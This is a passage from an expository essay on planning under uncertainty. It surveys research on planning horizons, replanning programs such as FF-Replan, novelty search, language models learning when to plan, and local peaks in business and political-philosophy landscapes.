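S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from trusting a faulty model. If we ignore changes in N, four times as much data justifies a horizon twice as long. But N grows with the horizon. At H = 1, normally only one policy could be optimal, which is to take the action with the largest immediate reward. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal at long horizons.

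The bound is too loose to set a horizon in practice, so Jiang and colleagues also ran tests. They generated 1,000 random problems of that size and had the planner learn each one from 5 to 50 random trips of ten steps. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead. The best horizon grew with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a problem where the planner had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of futures.

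This seems to contradict a theorem Good proved in 1967, which states that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But the theorem assumes that the agent takes full account of its own uncertainty, and the planners in these tests ignore theirs. It also assumes that getting the information leaves the world unchanged. *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates how this second assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

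Two later papers, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *POMRL* (2022), also report that more accurate models justify longer horizons. Planning too far ahead can worsen results even when a program replans after every step. The program in *HaM-World* (2026) does this, and its best horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at its usual six, and planning took three to five times as long.

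A horizon can also be too short to show the benefit of gathering information first. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that gives extra weight to information with one that counts only rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-weighting planner succeeded 22 percentage points more often in one test and 7 in another. At 0.9, the advantage disappeared because neither planner planned far enough ahead to make enough observations.

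A planner can choose its horizon by testing on held-out data. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. Checking only how well the model predicts the next step is less reliable. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one model, and the version that best predicted the next step was the worst at long-range planning. This result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule, because there were only three versions and they also differed in how much of the past they used.

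*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, looking further ahead where the model is more accurate, and its program learned more efficiently as a result. This can conflict with planning carefully around irreversible steps. The walker most needs to look far ahead near the gate that locks, but the walker's model may be less accurate there because few people who went through have come back to describe the other side.

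## What tests of planning programs show

A planner in an uncertain world can assume that everything will go as expected and make a new plan when something doesn't. Under the conditions of certainty equivalence, such as quadratic costs, planning on expected values works as well as planning that accounts for the uncertainty. Few planning problems meet those conditions, so researchers have had to test how well the shortcut works on other problems.

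### A winner that ignored the odds

The first international competition for probabilistic planning took place in 2004. In probabilistic planning, an action can have several outcomes, and the program knows the odds of each. Most of the entrants reasoned with these odds. The winner, FF-Replan, threw them away. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe its method:

1. It turns the problem into one without chance, where every action has a single certain outcome.
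2. It runs FF, the program that guides its search by ignoring the facts that actions delete, to find a plan for this simpler problem.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time.
4. If it reaches a state that the plan didn't predict, it runs FF again from there.

The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. Yoon and colleagues later tested a second version, which treats every possible outcome as a separate action. If a drive has a 10% chance of ending in a puncture, the first version plans as if punctures never happened, while the second plans as if the driver could choose whether to have one. The second version would do the same if the chance of a puncture were 90%.

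During the competition, a server simulated the world. It sent each program the starting state and the goal, received one action, drew an outcome at random and sent back the new state. Each program had up to 30 trials at each problem and 15 minutes for all 30.

The choice of problems helps explain the result. Of the 20 problems, 14 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a failed action only wastes time. If the program drops a block on the table, for example, it can pick it up again. The likeliest-outcome version reached the goal in all 30 trials on 12 of these 14 problems. It never reached the goal on the other two, apparently because FF took too long to find a plan.

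It did much worse on some of the remaining problems:

| Problem | Likeliest-outcome version | Any-outcome version | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Driving with few spare tyres | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Risky Tower of Hanoi | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Air travel | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The air travel problem has no dead ends. Each journey ends with an action that has a very small chance of working, which the traveller has to repeat until it works. The most likely outcome of each attempt is that nothing happens, so the most-likely-outcome version found no way for anyone to arrive.

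The other three problems do have dead ends. In the tyre problem, one route has spare tyres along the way and the other has none, and a driver with a puncture and no spare is stuck for good. Nothing in either version of FF-Replan favoured the route with spares. In the exploding-blocks problem, a block may go off when the program puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. A careful planner would keep putting each block down on one it doesn't need until the block goes off, and only then start building. FF-Replan doesn't do this, but all nine of its rivals failed every trial, including those that reasoned with probabilities but couldn't finish the calculation.

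### Dead ends that did less harm than expected

The 2006 competition had 135 problems, 15 in each of nine families, or domains. FF-Replan was not an official entrant, but Yoon and colleagues ran the any-outcome version on the same problems. It had the best success rate in five domains and the second best in the other four.

| Domain | Dead ends? | FF-Replan, any-outcome version | Best official entrant |
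|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated problems | No | 100% | 65% |
| Air travel | No | 100% | 27% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 100% |
| Blocks | No | 86% | 100% |
| Tyres | Yes | 82% | 91% |
| Driving through traffic lights | Yes | 71% | 56% |
| Catching balls | Yes | 54% | 23% |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52% | 43% |
| Scheduling | Yes | 51% | 54% |

FF-Replan reached the goal in 77% of trials across all nine domains, against 54% for FPG, the official winner. Its lead was smaller in domains with dead ends. In the four domains without them, FF-Replan succeeded in 95% of trials and FPG in 58%, a gap of 37 percentage points. In the five domains with dead ends, the rates were 62% and 50%, a gap of 12 points, though FF-Replan still came first in three of the five.

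Yoon and colleagues attributed those three wins mainly to speed, since FF could handle problems too large for programs that reasoned about probabilities. They also found that some dead ends were easy to avoid. The exploding-blocks problems were much easier than in 2004, and many of the tyre problems didn't require a careful choice of route. FF-Replan seems to have been lucky with punctures on the tyre problems that did. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most competition problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and suggested using a replanner to help design harder ones.

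How a program simplifies the problem also matters. The likeliest-outcome version, which had won in 2004, would have averaged only 41% in 2006, failing every trial in three domains. Even the any-outcome version can take many more actions than necessary to reach the goal. In the blocks domain, its successful trials took 73 actions on average, while a program called FOALP solved every problem with an average of 37.

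### When the surprise comes too late

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems a replanner can get wrong because it ignores the odds. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains their conditions in plain language:

- There is more than one way to the goal.
- The planner's choices affect which way it goes. If only luck decides, a better planner can't do any better.
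- There is a dead end that the planner can make less likely by choosing differently, and both the safer and the riskier choice still leave some chance of reaching the goal.

Their example, called climber, is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. There are people around, and if the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back up. The climber can also try to get down without it, with a 40% chance of falling and breaking their neck. (The introductory comment in the Thiébaux and Little (2008) problem file puts the odds at 50-50, but the code uses 40%.)

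Climbing down alone will most likely end in a safe landing, so the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan treats a safe landing as certain. It plans to climb down because that takes one step, while calling for help and using the ladder takes two. The any-outcome version makes the same plan if it looks for the shortest one, because it can choose the outcome in which the climber lands safely. Replanning after a fall doesn't help either version, because the fall kills the climber.

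A program can avoid this mistake by giving unlikely outcomes a higher penalty. An outcome with probability p gets a penalty of −log p, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Climbing down alone then has a penalty of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, while calling for help has no penalty because it always works.

This fix fails on other problems. Suppose the walker can take either an alley or a gate. The alley comes out in one of two courtyards, with equal odds, and both lead to the tower. The gate leads to the tower 60% of the time and otherwise locks the walker in. The alley always works, but each of its two outcomes has a probability of only 0.5, so its cost is 0.69. The gate's cost is 0.51, so the program chooses the gate.

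### Imagining many futures

Yoon and colleagues suggested repairing FF-Replan with hindsight optimisation. FF-Replan's any-outcome version plans as if it could choose how chance events turn out. With hindsight optimisation, the program instead draws the chance events at random in advance, makes the best plan for that future, and records the plan's first action. It repeats this for many random futures and takes the action that came up most often.

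This vote can still pick the wrong action in the roof example. Climbing down alone succeeds in about 60% of the imagined futures, and a program that prefers short plans would choose it in those, so climbing down would win the vote by about 60 to 40. The program does better if it scores each first action by how often the goal can still be reached afterwards. Calling for help then scores 100% and climbing down about 60%.

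Scoring can still favor the worse road, because the planner plans for each imagined future with its chance events already settled, while a real walker has to act before learning how they turn out. Suppose one road takes the walker to the tower 90% of the time. Another leads to a square with two unmarked gates, and a coin toss decides which one is a trap. The planner picks the safe gate in every imagined future, so the square scores 100%. A real walker would have to guess and would be trapped half the time.

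A simpler repair is policy rollout. The program simulates each possible next action many times, uses plain FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and averages the results. Simulated climbs without the ladder would end in death four times in ten, so the danger would show up in the averages before the program left the roof. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the exploding-blocks problems from 2006 and found a significant improvement over plain FF-Replan. But running many simulations before every action takes time, and speed was FF-Replan's main advantage.

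Later programs combine replanning with more careful methods. But according to Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, the leading ones still cannot guarantee a good solution, or even that the planner will reach the goal. Schmalz proposes a new replanner, CoGNeRe, to provide these guarantees.

### Judging a step by wandering at random

Policy rollout simulates each possible step and then lets a sensible program choose the steps that follow. A program can also find good steps by choosing the later ones at random. The walker would imagine wandering aimlessly from the far end of each street, then take the street from which wandering most often reaches the tower.

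Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how often this rule gives the best possible result. They used 155 environments that researchers commonly use to test learning programs: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated video games and 33 grid worlds. None involves chance, and each lasts between 10 and 200 steps. They listed every state of every environment, up to tens of millions, to calculate exactly which actions were best.

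Always taking the action with the best average result under random play was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. Whether this rule was optimal also helped predict where ordinary learning programs succeed. PPO, a widely used learning program, found an optimal way to play in 80 of these 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51.

The rule fails where a good route needs skill. Suppose the walker can take an easy road to a reward of 10 or cross a bridge to a reward of 100. Crossing the bridge requires choosing correctly among three options five times in a row. Random wandering succeeds once in 243 tries, which gives the bridge an average value of only about 0.4, so the walker takes the road.

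The walker can get this right by searching a few steps thoroughly before switching to random wandering. If they work out the turn onto the bridge and the first three steps across it, random wandering completes the last two steps one time in nine. The bridge is then worth 11, more than the road, so planning four steps is enough to choose a route that takes six.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a program called GORP on this idea. It tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random continuations. With A actions per step, they define the effective horizon as

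H = k + log_A(m),

for the k and m that make H smallest while still giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal way to play. If there are three actions, one step of search with 81 random continuations counts as 1 + 4 = 5 steps. Over a task of T steps, GORP needs T²·Aᴴ steps of experience. For T = 12, that is 144 × 243 = 34,992. In the worst case, a learner could need about 3.2 million.

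In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives an upper limit of about 180 million steps on the experience needed, compared with about 10²⁵ for the worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the better limit is loose. But across the environments that PPO solved, the limits based on the effective horizon ranked difficulty well. Their correlation with the experience PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case limits.

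This is good evidence that many standard tests need little deep planning. It is weaker evidence about acting in the world, because these programs learn over many attempts from the same starting state. A program that drives off a cliff can learn from the fall and start again. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out problems with random outcomes, and finding the exact effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment.

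### Going round in circles

A replanner can also fail without reaching a dead end, by repeating the same actions in a loop. FF-Replan stores a planned action for each state it has reached or that its plans predict. Together, these actions may not lead to the goal, and Yoon and colleagues suggest breaking out of loops as a future improvement.

Suppose the walker's map shows a street that somebody has since bricked up. If the walker reaches the wall and replans from the same map, they will get the same plan, so they have to cross the street off first. If the map has 20 doubtful streets, the walker can be blocked at most 20 times, because they cross one off each time.

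In the air travel problem, ruling out an action after it fails would be a mistake, since the traveller can only arrive by trying again. A planner therefore has to estimate whether a failure was bad luck or a sign that its model of the world is wrong. Suppose a walker reaches a stiff gate that has a 10% chance of being permanently locked, and that otherwise each push has a 50% chance of opening it. After three failed pushes, the chance that the gate is locked is 47%. After six, it is 88%, and the walker should probably try another way.

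Crossing off streets works only if the walker can still get to the tower from wherever the surprise leaves them, and can find out how. Suppose two gates lock behind whoever goes through, and the only person who knows which one leads to the tower goes home at five. After that, the route still exists, but the walker can't tell which gate to take. When a planner has incomplete information, its state includes the information it has, so it can reach a dead end by losing its last chance to get information it needs. A replanner that checks only whether some route to the tower exists would not detect this.

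### How often to look again

Even when every mistake is reversible, the planner has to decide how often to check its plan. Bratman and colleagues, who proposed that plans should be stable, designed an agent with a filter that rejects new options conflicting with its existing plans. An override makes the agent reconsider anyway when a problem or opportunity is important enough. The override's sensitivity sets the balance between keeping plans stable and dropping those that have gone wrong.

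A good filter has to take much less effort than the thinking it prevents. Suppose the walker hears about possible shortcuts along the way. Each takes three minutes to think over, and one in ten would save 20 minutes. A walker who considers all of them spends 30 minutes thinking for every 20 minutes saved. If they consider only the fifth that look most promising, and these always include the good one, they spend six minutes thinking to save 20.

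Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulated world for studying such strategies by experiment. A robot moves around a grid and fills holes with tiles. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while the robot is thinking, at a rate the experimenter controls. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which rarely reconsider a plan before finishing it, with cautious agents, which reconsider often. They found that commitment was an effective strategy, and that an agent's performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

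In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack then repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had to keep itself fueled, could carry several tiles at once and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so its program had more to compute. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial gave the robot enough time to move 80,000 squares.

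More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at every rate of change, although the gap was modest and wasn't statistically significant in the slowest or the fastest world. Beyond a certain point, scores didn't rise with more commitment or fall with less.

The benefit of ignoring new options was largest at intermediate rates of change. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little time. As the world speeds up, considering every option takes up more of the time the robot needs for acting. But in a very fast world the robot completes only a few tasks, so ignoring a good option is a bigger loss.

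These results support checking a plan less often than after every change, but not skipping checks entirely. Even the most committed agent could interrupt a plan occasionally, and it chose a new one after finishing each plan. A robot that reaches a hole too late loses only the points for filling it. If ignoring a change could end the trial, checking too rarely would be much more dangerous.

### Plans that expire before they are ready

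A replanner can also be too slow for its surroundings. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, measured how often this happens to a program that finds routes among moving obstacles. They used a map from a video game, a map with scattered obstacles and a map divided into rooms. On each map, they blocked and unblocked every location except the start and the goal at random times. They gave the program the times when each location would be free in advance.

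Planning took longer than the resulting plan stayed valid in 0.6% of problems on the video game map, 10.8% on the map with scattered obstacles, and 11.1% on the map with rooms. This happened even though the program usually planned in milliseconds. In these cases, the agent finishes planning, finds that it is too late to follow the plan, and has to start again. It may stay at the starting point forever, as in the procrastination paradox, but here the cause is slow computation.

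Thomas and colleagues' solution is to work out a fuller plan before the agent has to leave. In their example, a delivery robot is waiting for a meal. It can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute one. A train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40, and nobody knows when the food will be ready.

| Food ready | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |
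| 3:20 to 3:30 | Take the slow road | 20 minutes later |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train, then take the fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes later |

The robot can compute this table while the chef is cooking, then look up the answer when the food is ready. In the tests, a lookup took about a millionth of a second or less. Plans for every contingency usually grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Thomas and colleagues proved that this kind grows only linearly. The agent is uncertain only about its departure time, so it has far fewer contingencies to cover.

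Even so, working out the table can take a long time. The program tried to cover every departure in a 100-second period. Within 30 minutes, it succeeded on 60% of problems on the video game map, 78% on the map with scattered obstacles and 96% on the map with rooms. Within 100 seconds, it succeeded on 35%, 36% and 81%. The fuller plan therefore suits an agent that has to wait anyway. On most of the problems, an agent ready to leave could plan a single route and set off before that route expired.

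### When language models plan too often

In the Tileworld and on Thomas and colleagues' maps, the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. In turn-based games, the world stays the same until the agent moves. Even so, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning When to Plan* that language models that play such games by writing commands played worse when they planned before every move.

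The tests used two games. In one, the agent looks for a route through a network and can see only the part nearby. The other, Crafter, resembles a simplified Minecraft, in which the agent must survive, gather materials and make tools. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, either never wrote a plan or wrote a new one every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, with 100 runs for each setting. In both games it did best when it wrote new plans at an intermediate frequency. Tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a text adventure showed the same general pattern.

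In the network game, the agent that planned at every step retraced its steps the most. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes an agent switch back and forth between goals. They describe the resulting harm as proportional to f·(1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect plans could therefore replan constantly without harm. They offer the formula as a way of thinking about the problem and didn't measure its terms.

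A walker halfway between two bridges can run into the same trouble. Suppose each bridge is five streets away and the walker can't tell which is better. They arrive in five steps if they pick one and stick to it, but take 25 on average if they choose again at random at every corner. Reconsidering helps only if the walker has learned something since the last decision.

Models told to plan only when they needed to often planned at every step or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for the length of each plan.

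The trained model scored slightly higher than the larger untrained one (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% less text. It also did better than a version trained on the same games with the plans removed. When models practiced without the imitation stage, those that could write plans ended up worse than those that couldn't.

Practice made the model better at dropping plans that no longer suited the situation. It abandoned 41% of its plans for good reason, up from 35% after imitation alone, and completed 20%, up from 16%. Another language model judged the plans, so the exact figures are uncertain. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, the model planned less without playing much worse, possibly because it had learned to choose good moves without writing out its reasons.

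The trained model could also follow plans that a person wrote for it. With these plans it finished Crafter by collecting diamonds, which it never did alone. It could carry out each stage itself, so the person could give it just a direction and the next step or two, such as fighting a skeleton and then collecting the iron behind it.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best replanning frequency in these games may be different for stronger models. A stronger model might make better plans and lose less by replanning often, or it might need fewer written plans.

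## When the direction of the goal misleads

A walker can check the direction of a tower at every corner, use only streets they can walk back along, and still never reach it. Suppose the street that points most directly at the tower ends at a wall 50 metres short of it, and the only way round starts by leading away from the tower. From the wall, every other street looks worse, and checking the direction again doesn't help because the tower is still straight ahead.

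A walker in fog who heads 60 degrees away from the steepest way down will still descend, only more slowly, but can end up in the wrong valley.

### Local peaks

Suppose a restaurant owner must choose between cheap and fine ingredients, counter and table service, and low and high prices. The monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, depends on the combination.

| | Low prices | High prices |
|---|---|---|
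| Cheap ingredients, counter service | 5 | 1 |
| Cheap ingredients, table service | 3 | 1 |
| Fine ingredients, counter service | 2 | 4 |
| Fine ingredients, table service | 0 | 9 |

The owner now has cheap ingredients, counter service and low prices, and earns 5. Fine ingredients alone would cut that to 2, table service alone to 3, and high prices alone to 1. The owner is on a local peak, a position that no single change improves. The best combination earns 9, but an owner who makes one change at a time can reach it only through combinations that earn less than 5.

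Looking two changes ahead doesn't help, because the best the owner can reach that way is 4. The 9 is the only combination left, three changes away, so an owner who looks far enough ahead to find it has looked at all eight. An owner who starts from a random combination and always makes the best single change is equally likely to end up at 5 or 9.

The low peak exists because the effect of each choice depends on the others. High prices lose the owner 4 with cheap food at a counter but gain 9 with fine food at a table. If each choice always added or subtracted the same amount, the owner could always find the best combination by settling the three one at a time.

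Management researchers study this problem with the NK model, which they borrowed from biology. N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect each one's value. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged, meaning it has more local peaks. The firms in these models use local search, which *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026) describes as making small changes and keeping one only if it improves performance by the firm's own measure.

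### Rewarding robots for going somewhere new

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built simulated mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A small neural network steered a robot through each maze, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary program produced the networks by scoring a population of them, making slightly altered copies of the best ones, and repeating this many thousands of times.

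Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a robot. The first scored it on how close to the goal it ended its run. The second ignored the goal and scored it on novelty, meaning how far it ended from where other robots had ended. The third assigned scores at random, as a check.

The novelty score is the average distance from a robot's behaviour x to its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

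ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

In the maze, "distance" is the squared distance between end points. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops 10 metres from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 100, even if it is further from the goal.

| Scoring method | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
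|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, a robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal than the dead ends are. The program that rewarded closeness kept copying robots that had stopped in a dead end, and did no better than random scoring. Even in the easier maze, it tried about three times as many robots as the novelty program before one reached the goal.

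They found a smaller difference when they evolved a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The best robots from the novelty program walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the best from the program that rewarded distance. A robot usually falls over when it first swings its legs, so a program that rewards distance tends to discard the movement that walking needs.

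*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes from this line of work that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a program can learn from measuring its progress towards it.

Novelty search succeeded in the maze partly because the maze was closed. There were few new places to go, and a robot had to get round walls to reach them. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, the novelty program solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The program that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as sorting images into categories, where nothing limits the ways of being different. They also point out that novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggest using it to find rough solutions that a program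 with an ordinary objective can then refine.

The method also takes many attempts. In the harder maze, successful runs needed about 35,000 robots on average, all starting from the same place and none able to come to harm. A walker has only one body, and would eventually try the gate that locks if they tried everything new.

The experiments also tested only one measure of progress, straight-line distance to the goal. A program that rewarded robots for shortening the remaining route around the walls would not have led them into dead ends. But calculating the length of that route requires a map of the maze, and Lehman and Stanley's argument is about ambitious goals, for which nobody has a map.

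### A vehicle that kept heading for a place it no longer needed

A planner that has a map can still mislead a vehicle by passing on too little of the map. In 1987, engineers at Hughes Research Laboratories tested a self-driving off-road vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle. *Exploiting Map Plans as Resources for Action*, by David Payton, who worked at Hughes, describes a trial in which the vehicle had to cross open country without losing radio contact.

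The planning program worked out a route on a digital map and reduced it to a series of intermediate goals. The vehicle steered round obstacles using its sensors, and otherwise headed for the next goal. Goal 2 was on one side of a rock outcrop because the engineers expected the vehicle to lose its radio signal on the other.

The vehicle reached Goal 1. Obstacles then kept it from turning towards Goal 2, and it went round the wrong side of the outcrop. The radio kept working there, so the vehicle could have driven straight on to Goal 3, but it kept trying to reach Goal 2. Goal 2 was only there to keep the vehicle out of the radio shadow, but the list didn't include that reason. The list would have looked the same if Goal 2 had been the only gap in a cliff.

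A longer list with more explanations might have prevented this mistake, but Payton doubted that anyone could tell when such a list was complete. He proposed keeping the whole result of the route search instead. A standard program finds the best route by calculating a score for every square on the map, which is the lowest total penalty for travelling from that square to the final goal. Engineers normally read off one route from these scores and discard the rest. If they keep all the scores, each square has an arrow pointing to the neighbour with the lowest score, and the vehicle can follow the arrows from wherever it ends up.

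The arrows can't lead into a dead end. If a square has a score of 7 and the next square on its shortest route is 1 unit away, that next square must have a score of 6. Every square from which the goal is reachable therefore has a neighbour with a lower score. A walker stopped by the wall is 50 metres from the tower in a straight line, but might have to walk 600 metres to reach it, and the score measures the walking distance. The street that leads away from the tower has a lower score, so it no longer looks like a step backwards.

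Payton contrasts this with a method called a potential field, in which goals attract the vehicle, obstacles repel it, and a program adds up the forces. This method takes much less computation because it doesn't search, but the forces can cancel out and leave the vehicle stuck.

The vehicle would use the arrows as advice. Its sensors would still steer it around bushes and boulders too small for the map, and the arrows would influence whether it went left or right. If a mission allows either of two destinations, the vehicle can start without choosing one, and the arrows will lead it to one or the other depending on its position along the way.

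This remedy is close to a full plan, since it gives a best next step for every position. A computer can work out those steps for a map with a million squares, but this is much harder when the state has many parts. Errors in the map also make the arrows wrong. In the trial, the engineers were wrong about the radio shadow, and the arrows would have steered the vehicle away from ground it could safely have crossed. Payton suggested adding a signal-strength sensor, so that the vehicle would back up if it actually lost contact.

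### What a crude map adds

A firm that has to make twenty yes-or-no choices faces about a million combinations, and nobody can look up the profit from each. Its managers may still have a rough idea of which combinations are good. *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) simulates firms that combine such an idea with local search.

The crude map in Winter, Cattani and Dorsch's *The Value of Moderate Obsession* shows only some of the firm's choices. It scores each combination of those choices by averaging over all possible settings of the choices it leaves out. The firm picks the best-looking region on the map and then improves its position there by local search.

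The restaurant owner can do this with a map that shows only ingredients. The four combinations with cheap ingredients earn 2.5 on average, and the four with fine ingredients earn 3.75. The owner switches to fine ingredients, and profit falls from 5 to 2. If the owner then keeps the fine ingredients and improves the rest, high prices raise profit to 4 and table service raises it to 9. But an owner who can undo the first change will do so, because returning to cheap ingredients raises profit back to 5. The map therefore helps only if the owner keeps the fine ingredients while profit is below 5.

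This fits Gavetti and Levinthal's finding that crude maps were a powerful guide at the start of the search and helped later by limiting where firms looked. AcaWiki's *Looking forward and looking backward*, a reader's summary of the paper, adds that firms with such maps tended to dominate when the simulation included competition for survival.

A map can also do harm when its averages are correct. Suppose the owner's map shows only the type of service. Table service earns 3.25 on average and counter service 3, so the owner switches to table service and keeps it. Profit falls from an already poor level to 3, and adding only fine ingredients or only high prices would not raise it.

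Changing to the ingredients map would solve this owner's problem. Switching to fine ingredients would cut profit to 0, but raising prices would then bring it to 9. Gavetti and Levinthal found that changing maps could be valuable because it turns the firm's attention to a different part of the problem. But the firm may also lose practical knowledge it gained with the old map. In the simulations that AcaWiki summarises, firms that changed maps did much worse than firms that kept theirs.

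In these simulations, no map was systematically better than another. In *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, Csaszar and Levinthal (2016) built a model in which some maps are better, and firms can search for both better maps and better policies. Firms that were short of time did best by improving their policies with the map they had. Over longer periods, dividing their effort between maps and policies worked better. Under some conditions, a more accurate map led to worse results. Searching for a map can take a long time, since a business with 20 relevant features has 190 possible maps that show just two of them.

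Managers often borrow their rough plan from another business that seems similar. Farjoun (2008) discusses a later simulation by Gavetti, Levinthal and Jan Rivkin in which firms copy broad policies from a similar industry and then search locally. This works especially well when managers can identify what distinguishes their own industry from others.

### How firmly to hold a direction

Winter and colleagues looked for a balance between undoing every change that loses money, which keeps the owner on the low peak, and never undoing any, which may take the owner past the high one. They simulated firms searching for high ground on a landscape of 64 by 64 squares. Each firm started on flat land near one corner with its own fixed preferred direction. At each step it scored the eight neighbouring squares by how much higher they were and how well they matched that direction, then moved to the square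 with the best score.

The heights below are averages for 500 firms on each of 100 landscapes. The highest point on a landscape is typically about 100. The firms' preferred directions were centred on the line from the starting corner to the middle of the landscape.

| Weight on the preferred direction | Rugged landscape | Smooth landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 94 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 9 |

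On rugged ground, firms that gave their direction little weight often stopped on a low peak near the start. Firms that gave it moderate weight continued past the low peaks but stayed on the high ones, whose steep sides kept them from leaving. Firms that gave it heavy weight crossed the high ground and kept going towards the far edge. On smooth ground, giving the direction little weight worked best because there were few low peaks to escape.

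The firms' directions didn't need to be very accurate. When they were off by 22.5 degrees on average, firms that gave their direction moderate weight still reached 81 on rugged ground, compared with 62 for those that gave it light weight. But the best land usually lay towards the middle, because Winter and colleagues arranged it that way. The simulation therefore shows that a roughly correct direction is worth following despite some losses, but a firm can't tell from the losses alone whether it has one.

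### Whether reformers need a picture of the ideal

Political philosophers have debated the same problem in relation to justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen holds that people can judge which of two possible societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just one would be like, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. A reformer can find and remove clear injustices, such as famine, which is close to the piecemeal reform that Karl Popper recommended.

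Sen adds that even knowing the ideal wouldn't settle the comparison, because an option can be closer to the ideal and still be worse. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may like a mixture of the two least, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that a reformer who wants a fully just society also has to consider where each step leads. If only the lower of two small peaks is on the way to Everest, the reformer should climb that one, and has to know where Everest is to choose it. The restaurant owner who earns 5 is on the higher of two small peaks, since fine food at a counter with high prices earns only 4 but is one change away from 9.

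In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus used rugged landscapes to work out when this reply succeeds. If the landscape of justice is smooth, a society can reach the top by making one improvement after another, and Sen is right that it doesn't need the ideal. If the landscape is extremely rugged, knowing the ideal doesn't help either, because a society close to the ideal may be terrible. Knowing the ideal is useful only when the landscape is moderately rugged.

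Gaus then argued that people understand societies like their own much better than very different ones, so their picture of a distant ideal is probably wrong in important ways. A society may therefore have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal in another direction. Gaus thought this counted heavily against pursuing an ideal, and preferred an open society in which people with different views explore different possibilities.

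Simmons is right that a series of improvements can lead to the wrong peak, but his remedy requires knowledge that Gaus doubts anyone has. The simulations by Winter and colleagues allow for a position between the two, since a rough direction can be useful even when nobody knows exactly where the peak is. But in the same simulations, firms that held to an ideal whatever happened did worst on every landscape without a general slope in their favour.

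### When meeting one more condition makes things worse

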